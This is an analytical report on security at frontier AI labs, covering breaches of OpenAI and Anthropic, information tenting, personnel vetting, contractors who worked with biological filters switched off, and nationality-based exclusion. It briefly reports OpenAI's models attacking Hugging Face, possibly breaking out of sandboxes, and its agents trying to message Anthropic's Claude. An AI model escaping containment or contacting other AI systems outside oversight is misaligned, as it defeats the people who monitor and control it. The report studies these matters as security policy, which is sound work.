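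Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", three people told Reuters. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, so that OpenAI would in effect be doing China's research. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said on a podcast that this happened after he raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied it and disagreed with his description of its security, and Tom's Hardware reports that he was dismissed for leaking information. It isn't clear from the public record who is right. Either way, other employees saw a critic leave and had no way to examine the reasons, which could easily have discouraged them from going to the board.

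Evidence about the wider industry is thinner. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs for a study coordinated with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and that some people ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. They didn't name the labs, to protect their sources, so these habits could be common across the industry or limited to one company.

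They also described a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the lab's own, though a thief might not release a stolen model publicly. The story had passed through at least two people before it reached the newspaper. Edouard Harris, one of the founders, claimed that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example. The State Department said the assessment didn't necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

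### OpenAI's tents

In 2025 OpenAI became much stricter about who could see its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a practice called "information tenting", which lets employees see or discuss a project only if they have clearance for it. The team behind the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could talk about it only with cleared colleagues. OpenAI's fingerprint checks and offline systems were part of the same effort. The company said these steps were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident.

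City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. Tents make more sense as protection against spies and careless talk than against distillation, which needs no one on the inside. US officials had been warning about industrial espionage.

City AM reported that the restrictions frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, though nobody seems to have published a measurement of the delay. The outlet also raised the worry that fear of Chinese spying would turn into suspicion of employees of Asian descent, who make up a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff. This would be unfair, and it would also weaken security, because employees who feel under suspicion are less likely to report a mistake or an approach from a foreign official.

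### What employees described in 2026

The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). They wrote months before OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet the release schedule, and the employees said OpenAI added no protections.

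This is better evidence than most of the earlier accounts because the reporters saw the messages, and in this case managers apparently didn't act on warnings. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since the models could have broken out anyway and only set off an alarm sooner. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company had internal channels for safety concerns and took any reports seriously. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

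The Reuters investigation in November found that OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, a "monorepo", where anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own job. It also found that employees often modified the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which researchers test models, and did not always check the changes for security problems.

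OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo did not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. It also said it now reviewed its internal tools regularly. It did not deny having a monorepo, so it is fairly well established that some code was widely readable, but OpenAI and the sources disagree about how much of it would help a competitor. OpenAI could have had both the tents and the monorepo if it restricted its most sensitive projects and left the ordinary code around them open. Some of what the sources described may also be out of date, since one of them agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

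The size of a lab's monorepo may once have deterred some attackers, but labs that relied on size to protect their code have lost that protection, partly because of their own products. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 350 days to read a repository of 10 million lines. An AI model could read all of it for about $500, assuming 10 tokens (word fragments) a line and a price of $5 per million tokens.

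Employees' accounts of management's motives deserve more caution. Most of the sources are anonymous, some have left, and the Times and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote under his own name that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protecting itself.

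Much more of this reporting is about OpenAI than any other lab, but that doesn't show that the others have better security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research non-profit, told the Times that OpenAI's security seemed very bad but that its competitors were not much better.

### Outsiders who got in

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, broke into OpenAI through a flaw in the software behind its public discussion forum. They gained access to some employees' accounts and, through them, to internal code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they stopped once they had proof, and that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it. The researchers used an Anthropic model with some restrictions relaxed for approved security work. They said an older model had failed and its successor, released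 the same day, produced a working attack in about three hours, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. OpenAI confirmed the incident and the repair to AFP.

OpenAI fixed the flaw within 14 hours, which is fast, but its manner towards the researchers was less encouraging. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, told the Times that nobody acted on his report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed it and paid him $500. If researchers who report flaws are met with irritation and small payments, some will stop looking, and a few might sell what they find to someone else.

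In the autumn, Cathedral Systems, a start-up that sells cybersecurity to the US government, entered Anthropic's internal systems through business software made by other companies. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff had failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral said it could read meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, those messages included discussion of Anthropic's most advanced models.

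Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or weights. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Anthropic also notified federal officials. OpenAI did not do so in 2023. In Anthropic's view, Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

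Both companies have an interest in their own version. A frightening report is good advertising for a security company, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His view deserves more weight than either company's, although he also works in the industry.

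Infobae argues that each lab is like two companies, one that guards the models closely and another that handles payroll and chat on the same software as any ordinary business. This describes well how the intruders got in, but Infobae goes too far in claiming that the defenses around the models repelled them. Hacktron stopped voluntarily, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Nobody knows how far a hostile group would have got with another month. Algorithmic secrets are also largely outside those defenses.

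OpenAI's recent response suggests it has changed its attitude to outsiders. On 2 November it announced that it had hired Cathedral to test its defences alongside its own staff. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical findings, with a maximum of $172,000 for exceptional ones, according to a company post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. That is a small sum for a frontier lab. A better test of the change is whether outsiders can get a good report taken seriously without knowing someone at the company.

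### The case for openness

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, for good reasons. Reuters mentions that openness attracts staff and encourages the kind of creativity that leads to breakthroughs. The field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work freely and make their names by publishing it. A lab that forbids this must offer something else or accept weaker candidates. Openness also speeds up research, because a scientist who can read about a colleague's failed experiment doesn't have to repeat it.

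Open discussion also catches errors. Suppose each colleague who reads about an experiment has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 18% with 20 readers and about 95% with 300. Real colleagues share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller, but if only 20 people can read about an experiment, they could plausibly miss a flaw that the rest of the company would have caught. In a safety test, such a flaw might make a dangerous model look safe.

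Outsiders also need some openness to check a lab's safety claims. Frenkel and colleagues noted that in late September an independent group of engineers and researchers published new details of the Hugging Face incident, including attempts by OpenAI's agents to message Anthropic's Claude. If OpenAI had kept the whole incident secret, the public would have had only OpenAI's judgement of how serious it was.

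Supporters of tighter security can reply that need-to-know rules don't have to cover everything. A lab could restrict its weights, a small number of training methods and any dangerous discoveries, while publishing its safety tests and incident reports. Most employees would barely notice the restrictions. OpenAI's description of its separate repositories suggests that it is trying something similar with its code.

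The reply works well for model weights, because hardly anyone needs to see them to check a claim about safety, but less well where a safety finding is itself a dangerous secret. Other people could build an attack from a full account of how a model escaped from a sandbox, or get past a safeguard by reading a full account of why it failed. The encryption discoveries are an extreme case, because outside cryptographers can't check Anthropic's and OpenAI's reassurances without seeing the method.

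A company employee also decides which findings are secret, and could easily restrict a test result because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference. The lab could let a few independent reviewers read the restricted material under a confidentiality agreement. They would catch some abuses, but they can't replace the scrutiny of hundreds of colleagues.

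Need-to-know rules can also keep employees from learning about problems they would have reported. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives could do so because they knew how the company was testing its models. Strict rules would have limited that knowledge to the people running the tests, who were under pressure to finish them. So a lab that restricts access probably needs better channels for warnings, and it should set them up first.

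### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron asked the Times why OpenAI was using Slack to build its "nuclear Manhattan projects". The US nuclear weapons laboratories have faced the conflict between science and secrecy since the 1940s and have not handled it especially well.

In March 1999, amid allegations of Chinese espionage, President Clinton asked a panel of his intelligence advisers to examine security at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Former senator Warren Rudman led the panel, which interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days. Its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999), described a deep-rooted culture of "low regard for and, at times, hostility to security issues". Some of the scientists thought, often correctly, that the administrators who wrote the rules didn't understand the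 research.

The same warnings had recurred for more than 25 years. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. Recommendations from a task force in 1990 had almost disappeared two years later. One laboratory, Sandia, answered to nine security organisations, and senior officials usually said "It depends" when the panel asked to whom they reported.

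The laboratories were good at physical security. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed security officer. But in 1997 the department spent only $2.3 million on counterintelligence, out of a budget of $3.7 million, and thousands of foreign scientists visited the key laboratories each year with little tracking of what they discussed. The panel remarked that a foreign agent probably couldn't shoot his way in but could apply for a pass and strike up a conversation. The AI labs of 2026 have a similar weakness, since they guard their weights but leave their office software exposed. The panel also couldn't establish how much the laboratories had lost. In most cases it could plausibly infer espionage but not prove it, and it thought the damage might be unknowable.

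The panel concluded that the Department of Energy could not reform itself. It proposed moving the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent one. Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency and created the National Nuclear Security Administration, along the lines of a compromise described in the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*.

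By the autumn of 2000, despite the new agency, there had been further controversy over security breaches, and the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead another commission. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre wrote that he had expected to deal mainly with the breaches and the department's harsh response to them, but had found that the vitality of science at some of the country's best laboratories was at risk. His commission warned that the department's policies could damage its security as well as its science. Rudman's panel had partly predicted this, writing that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough without a change in attitudes.

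The two reviews also differed on control of the security budget. Rudman's panel complained that weak control had let managers divert funds to other priorities. Hamre's commission thought only the laboratory director, who is also responsible for the science, should control the budget. AI labs have to make the same choice. A head of research who controls the security budget will probably choose measures that fit the work, but may also divert the money when a competitor gets ahead.

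A frontier lab also has a shorter chain of command than the Department of Energy. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, so it is clear who is responsible. Clearer lines of authority, the panel's main remedy, would therefore help OpenAI less. Its leaders can also change course quickly. In August, one of them moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. But they can reverse such changes just as quickly, without needing approval from Congress.

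The nuclear laboratories competed with one another for contracts and talent, which the panel thought distracted them from security. But they didn't sell to the public, whereas a delay at an AI lab can send customers to a rival within weeks. The government owned the laboratories and could give them orders, yet officials still disputed and delayed a presidential directive on security in 1998. A private company has less reason to obey such a directive unless a law or contract requires it to.

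A warhead design can stay useful for decades, but many training methods probably lose most of their value within a year or two, as competitors find them independently or develop better ones. An AI lab could therefore set an end date for keeping many of its secrets and accept the drawbacks of a closed project only until then. An end date would not suit the encryption findings, which will stay dangerous until the last important system has moved to new algorithms.

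## Vetting the people who have access

Personnel vetting means checking people's backgrounds and ties before granting them access, and repeating the checks for as long as they have it. Need-to-know rules limit how much material any one employee can take, while vetting reduces the chance that someone with access will want to take it or be forced to by an outsider. A lab needs vetting as well as need-to-know rules because a few people need access to the most valuable material for any work to get done.

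### The steps of a vetting system

A typical company checks a new employee's criminal record and previous jobs, and often does nothing more. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on applying personnel security methods to AI systems, calls these checks "pre-trust measures" because the organisation carries them out before deciding to trust someone. A fuller system also covers the years when the person has access and the day they leave.

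Vetting starts with the lab listing what each role can reach, directly or indirectly, and ranking the roles by that access. Job titles are a poor guide, since an administrator who can reset other people's passwords may be able to reach more than a vice president can. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 uses five "sensitivity levels". Everyone gets a baseline check, and at the top two levels the vetting includes verified interviews with the employee and with people who know them.

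The lab also has to confirm a candidate's identity before hiring them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some of them ran "laptop farms", where company laptops sit in an American building while someone abroad controls them. A criminal-record check on a stolen identity comes back clean, so meeting the candidate in person may catch more impostors than another database search.

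A new employee who passes vetting should still start with limited access and get more only when their work requires it. The SL5 draft's two-person rule applies even to staff who have passed its most thorough checks.

Rechecks matter because people's circumstances change. An employee who had no debts when hired may be in serious financial trouble four years later, or may have started a company abroad. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

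Between rechecks, security staff watch for misuse, such as an engineer downloading documents about a project they don't work on. The SL5 draft sets more intensive monitoring for more sensitive roles. Heavy monitoring of everyone would leave staff with much less privacy, and competitors could use that to recruit them.

When someone leaves, the lab should withdraw all access the same day, including accounts on outside services, which are easy to forget. Anyone planning to take files will probably do so before resigning, so security staff should also review the person's downloads from the last few months. Thiergart and colleagues also propose restrictions after employment for the most sensitive roles. These may be difficult to impose in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A lab there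 can still hold former employees to confidentiality.

### Clearances and tailored investigations

Before the US government gives someone a security clearance to see classified information, investigators look at the person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, employment and social media, and sometimes at mental health treatment. They may also use a polygraph. A lab can't copy all of this, because federal law bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests and limits what they may ask about an applicant's health.

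Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to go beyond commercial checks. The government could extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. Or an investigator could use selected parts of that process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

| | Ordinary commercial check | Tailored investigation | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
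| Who runs it | A screening company that the lab hires | Private investigators, with a government agency for some parts | A government agency |
| What it can find | Convictions, invented jobs or degrees | Also debts, undisclosed businesses and doubts among former colleagues | All of these, plus matches in intelligence files |
| Open to non-citizens | Yes | Yes | Only in rare cases |
| What happens to someone who lies | Usually loses the job | Usually loses the job, and may commit a crime if they lie to a federal agency | May commit a crime |
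| What a pass allows | Whatever access the lab chooses | Whatever access the lab chooses | Classified information that the job requires |

The biggest practical difference between government and private vetting is that only the government can search intelligence files. A private investigator can discover that an engineer owns a company in Shanghai but has no way of knowing that the engineer's business partner works for an intelligence service, which a government agency might know. So a tailored investigation without government help will miss some of the people a lab most needs to find. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies, but Gekker and colleagues think the legal authority for extending parts of the clearance system to private jobs still needs to be worked out.

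The government grants security clearances only for classified work, so a lab can't get them simply to have its staff vetted. The company itself also needs a facility clearance, which involves security officers, training and approved premises. Once cleared, staff can see classified warnings about who is targeting the lab, including attackers the company may not otherwise know about.

For most sensitive jobs at a lab, the tailored investigation seems the better choice, mainly because it doesn't exclude researchers who aren't citizens. A clearance makes more sense for the small group that works directly with intelligence agencies, for example on the encryption findings. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were fairly restrained about vetting, ranking stronger background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and leaving them out of their ten most important priorities.

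*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security. Aldrich Ames, for example, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, had a clearance and passed two polygraph tests while spying. A lab should therefore work out what it would lose if one of its vetted employees were a spy, and limit access until it could tolerate that loss.

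### The former Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files in May 2022. The files covered the chips and software that Google uses to turn thousands of processors into one AI supercomputer, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). Around the time he began copying them, Ding was discussing a senior job with a technology company in China, and by 2023 he was founding his own.

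In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, but the trade-secret convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and that the judge found too little evidence of this.

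Chhabria then sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. A court has found that he stole from Google, but no finding that he spied for China still stands. The Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November mentioned only the January verdict, so this is easy to miss.

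A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because Ding had been in the United States since 2010 and the thefts began three years after he joined. A second check in 2023 might have found something. According to prosecutors, he had by then visited the Chinese company, taken part in investor meetings and founded a business, all without telling Google.

Monitoring might have caught him too, though he made that harder. Prosecutors said he pasted material from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google entrance so he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. Comparing badge records with his laptop's location could have exposed this, if he had the laptop with him. In the end Google learned of a public presentation he had given to investors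 in China.

His lawyer argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets when thousands of employees had access to them, and that Google "chose openness over security". The jury evidently didn't accept this defence, but it seems a fair criticism of Google's security. Vetting thousands of people thoroughly costs far more than reducing the number who can open the files.

### The OpenAI engineer

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is much less settled. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to National Herald's *US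 charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. He has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors have since expanded their allegations. In a filing of 23 November, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, and a photograph of a confidential partnership document. They said many of the recordings may contain trade secrets and that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* also reports that he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and that his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The investigation that NDTV carried adds that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an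 AI start-up in the kingdom. This could be part of a plot or ordinary recruiting.

On November 24, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, over prosecutors' objection. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes the defence motion as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. The bail ruling doesn't decide his guilt, and he is still charged only with illegal recording, though he is also suspected of espionage.

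OpenAI hadn't authorised Alfozan to enter the conference room, but surveillance footage allegedly shows him inside it on 5 October. If he was there, a lock that opened only for authorised badges would have helped, whatever a background check found. OpenAI could also require staff in sensitive roles to report job offers from foreign governments and their representatives. A spy would ignore the rule, but honest employees would have a simple way to stay out of trouble, and the company could act early if it found that someone had failed to report an offer.

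A grand jury has also indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors allege that some of the data went to Iran. The allegations are unproven, but they are a reason not to design vetting around China alone.

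### Contractors

Many people with access to a lab's models don't work for the lab. Outside companies supply contractors who rate a model's answers and try to provoke bad ones, and the lab trains the model on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed about these contractors.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on these contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had this access, and the vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted them. According to the report, many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's categories of chemical and biological danger. Before April 2026, a would-be weapons maker could probably have got a job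 at one of the vendors.

Nobody appears to have exploited the gap. Anthropic used one of its models to search the contractors' side of the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic did the review itself, using its own model. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

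Contractors were also behind the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The route they used stayed open for several weeks, and the model ran without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic learned of the problem only after an outside tip, and then contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic could not realistically have given all 50,000 contractors a deep background check. If each check cost $5,000, the total would be $250 million, and many contractors stay only briefly. It would be cheaper to leave the filters on for nearly everyone and investigate the few hundred people whose work requires turning them off, which would cost $1.5 million for 300 people. The lab can also require vendors to meet a minimum standard and inspect a sample of their checks.

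### Why most people flagged are innocent

Hostile insiders are rare, so even an accurate check flags more honest people than hostile ones. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them hostile, and uses a check that catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The check would flag four of the hostile employees and about 100 of the 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 4% of the people flagged would be hostile, and one hostile employee would pass.

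A lab that dismissed everyone with a flag would lose about 25 honest employees for each spy it removed, so it should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a second, more careful investigation again catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, about 13 people are still under suspicion afterwards, of whom three are hostile. Far fewer innocent people are under suspicion, but the lab now misses nearly two of the original five hostile people instead of one. Each further round clears more innocent people but also misses more hostile ones. If a well-trained spy fools both investigators for the same reason, the second round adds less than calculated here.

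Repeated checks have a similar drawback. If a lab repeats the first check every year and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of honest employees, about 480 people, will have had at least one false alarm after five years. In practice, the check would often wrongly flag the same employees each year, such as those with family abroad or an old bankruptcy, which is worse for them.

Thorough checks work better on a small group. If 200 of the 5,000 staff can reach the weights or the most valuable methods, the same check wrongly flags only four of them, and investigators can look carefully at each case. A flagged person may also be more likely to be hostile, since a spy will try to get one of those 200 jobs. If two of the five hostile insiders have succeeded, more than a quarter of the people flagged in that group will be hostile. Limiting access therefore makes vetting more accurate as well as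 less important.

Innocent people also need a way to clear themselves. A flagged employee could move to less sensitive work on full pay while someone outside their management reviews the case. They should be told the reason, unless it comes from a secret source, and get a chance to answer it. US law already requires something like this when a lab uses an outside screening company, because the lab must give someone a copy of the company's report before rejecting them over it. A fair appeal also helps security, because employees who expect one are more likely to admit to debts, or to say that an official from their home country has contacted their parents.

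### Vetting by nationality

Some officials would prefer a simpler rule that keeps foreigners away from the best models, and they have a serious argument. China's intelligence law requires citizens to support intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live within its reach. Even an engineer who has no wish to spy may be pressured to do it.

But nationality is a crude stand-in for such pressure. Suppose 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 staff are foreign, including four of the five hostile insiders. Excluding all 2,000 would catch the same four people as the check in the earlier example, but it would also remove 1,996 honest employees, whereas the check flagged 100 for a closer look. The fifth insider, who is American, would still have access.

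US law restricts this kind of exclusion too. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin. Immigration law forbids most discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders, but gives workers on temporary visas less protection. Both laws make exceptions when a statute, presidential order or similar government requirement imposes the restriction, but a lab can't create an exception by deciding on its own that a job is important to national security.

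Export rules, by contrast, give labs a reason to check whether someone is a foreign person. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and may need a licence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a model's output can be controlled technology even if the model isn't. For example, someone testing an unreleased model on nuclear or biological questions might receive an answer that the rules cover. The lab can't know this until the model has answered, so it has to consider the tester's status before the test.

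A lab may therefore have to ask about nationality for export licensing but avoid using the answer in hiring. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. SpaceX had cited export rules to defend its practices. The department dropped the case in 2025.

The export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files, and Alfozan has a green card. A lab that barred everyone the rules define as a foreign person would have given both men the same access as an American. Barring green-card holders as well would cover both men, but it would conflict with the discrimination laws and affect many more people.

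It would also deprive labs of a lot of talent. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top-tier researchers working at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. The figures are four years old, and they cover universities as well as companies. A first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality, because many of these people have since become Americans. Still, a frontier lab that lost even half of its Chinese-educated researchers would probably have trouble staying at the frontier, and some of those researchers would take what they know to its competitors abroad.

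### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic was under something close to exclusion by nationality. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it would need a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and also cut off its own foreign-person employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access.

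Homeland Security Newswire calls the result a mixed message, because the presidential memorandum that offered help with vetting had come out only a week earlier. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had previously suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The resolution applied only to the two models, so the department could try the same thing with another model or lab.

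The episode is an imperfect test of excluding foreign staff because most of the disruption came from losing customers, whose nationality Anthropic did not know. Employers know which of their workers are foreign, so a rule covering only staff would have been easier to apply. The quick withdrawal therefore doesn't show that such a rule would fail. No one has published an estimate of how much work the company lost or an assessment of whether the controls stopped a theft.

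The licence requirement made no distinction between a foreign researcher whom Anthropic had trusted with its weights for five years and an anonymous customer overseas, and it did not apply to American employees, whatever their debts or loyalties. Homeland Security Newswire argues for a published framework based on the risk of particular kinds of access. With one, a lab would at least know in advance which foreign employees it needs to vet more thoroughly. It could then ask everyone in a sensitive role, including Americans, the same questions about foreign ties.

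### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States has already tried an enforcement campaign focused on one country. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter the theft of American technology.

Some of the espionage it pursued was real. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited experts from aviation companies by inviting them to give talks in China. A jury convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Investigators caught him partly because a GE engineer he had approached cooperated with the FBI.

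Many other cases had little to do with theft. MIT Technology Review analysed 77 of the cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. A growing number concerned academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been found guilty or pleaded guilty. Some defendants were abroad and some cases were still open, so the low number of convictions doesn't mean the rest were innocent. But a court acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after his arrest.

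The damage went beyond the defendants. The programme was meant to keep knowledge in the country, but it seems to have encouraged some of the people who had that knowledge to leave. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, 61% said they had considered leaving the United States. That doesn't show how many left, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer.

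Ding's case shows that a lab can lose valuable technology to an employee starting a business in China, and the wider record doesn't refute the espionage concern. But the record suggests that investigators who start with a group of people and then search for offences will find many paperwork violations and fairly few spies. A lab that starts with its most sensitive roles will vet fewer people and have a better reason to vet each one.

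### What the labs have disclosed about their own vetting

Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about how they vet their own employees. OpenAI has mentioned an insider-risk programme among its defences and says it invests in protection against insiders. Anthropic has been more open about its weaknesses. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it claims to stop, and it has now described how weakly its vendors screened contractors. Outsiders still can't tell whether an engineer with access to the model weights has had anything more than a commercial background check.

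*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that a lab's risk report could summarise its pre-hiring checks for high-risk roles and list cases in which employees or contractors broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm. Neither company appears to have published a full account of this kind. It also isn't public how often they recheck staff, what happens to someone they flag, or whether an employee can appeal.

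It is also unclear how much the frontier labs teach their researchers about foreign recruitment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that employees of US defence contractors who hold clearances must complete insider-threat training. They learn how foreign recruiters approach people and where to report such approaches. The programme behind this requirement does not apply to labs without classified work.

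The labs have a decent reason for some of this secrecy. *I'm Sorry Dave* calls personnel security an arms race, and a spy who knew which records a lab searches could prepare for the search. Publishing totals carries much less risk. A lab could report how many people can reach its weights, what share of them it rechecked in the past year, and how many flagged employees turned out to have done nothing wrong.

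## How much of a lab's effort goes to safety research

Safety research is work on making models behave as intended. At a frontier lab, it competes for resources with capability research, which makes models more able, and with serving customers. Critics often ask labs to devote a larger share of their effort to safety research, but they don't always say how to measure that share. An outsider could measure it by staff, computing power (compute), money or publications, and the results can differ widely for the same lab.

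Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 150 of them work on safety. They use 4% of the research compute, because they mostly study finished models while their colleagues train new ones. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers' pay, safety gets about 5% of the money. Half of the lab's published papers are about safety, because it keeps its training methods secret. The lab could truthfully report its safety share as 4%, 5%, 15% or 50%, depending on whether it counts compute, spending, researchers or papers.

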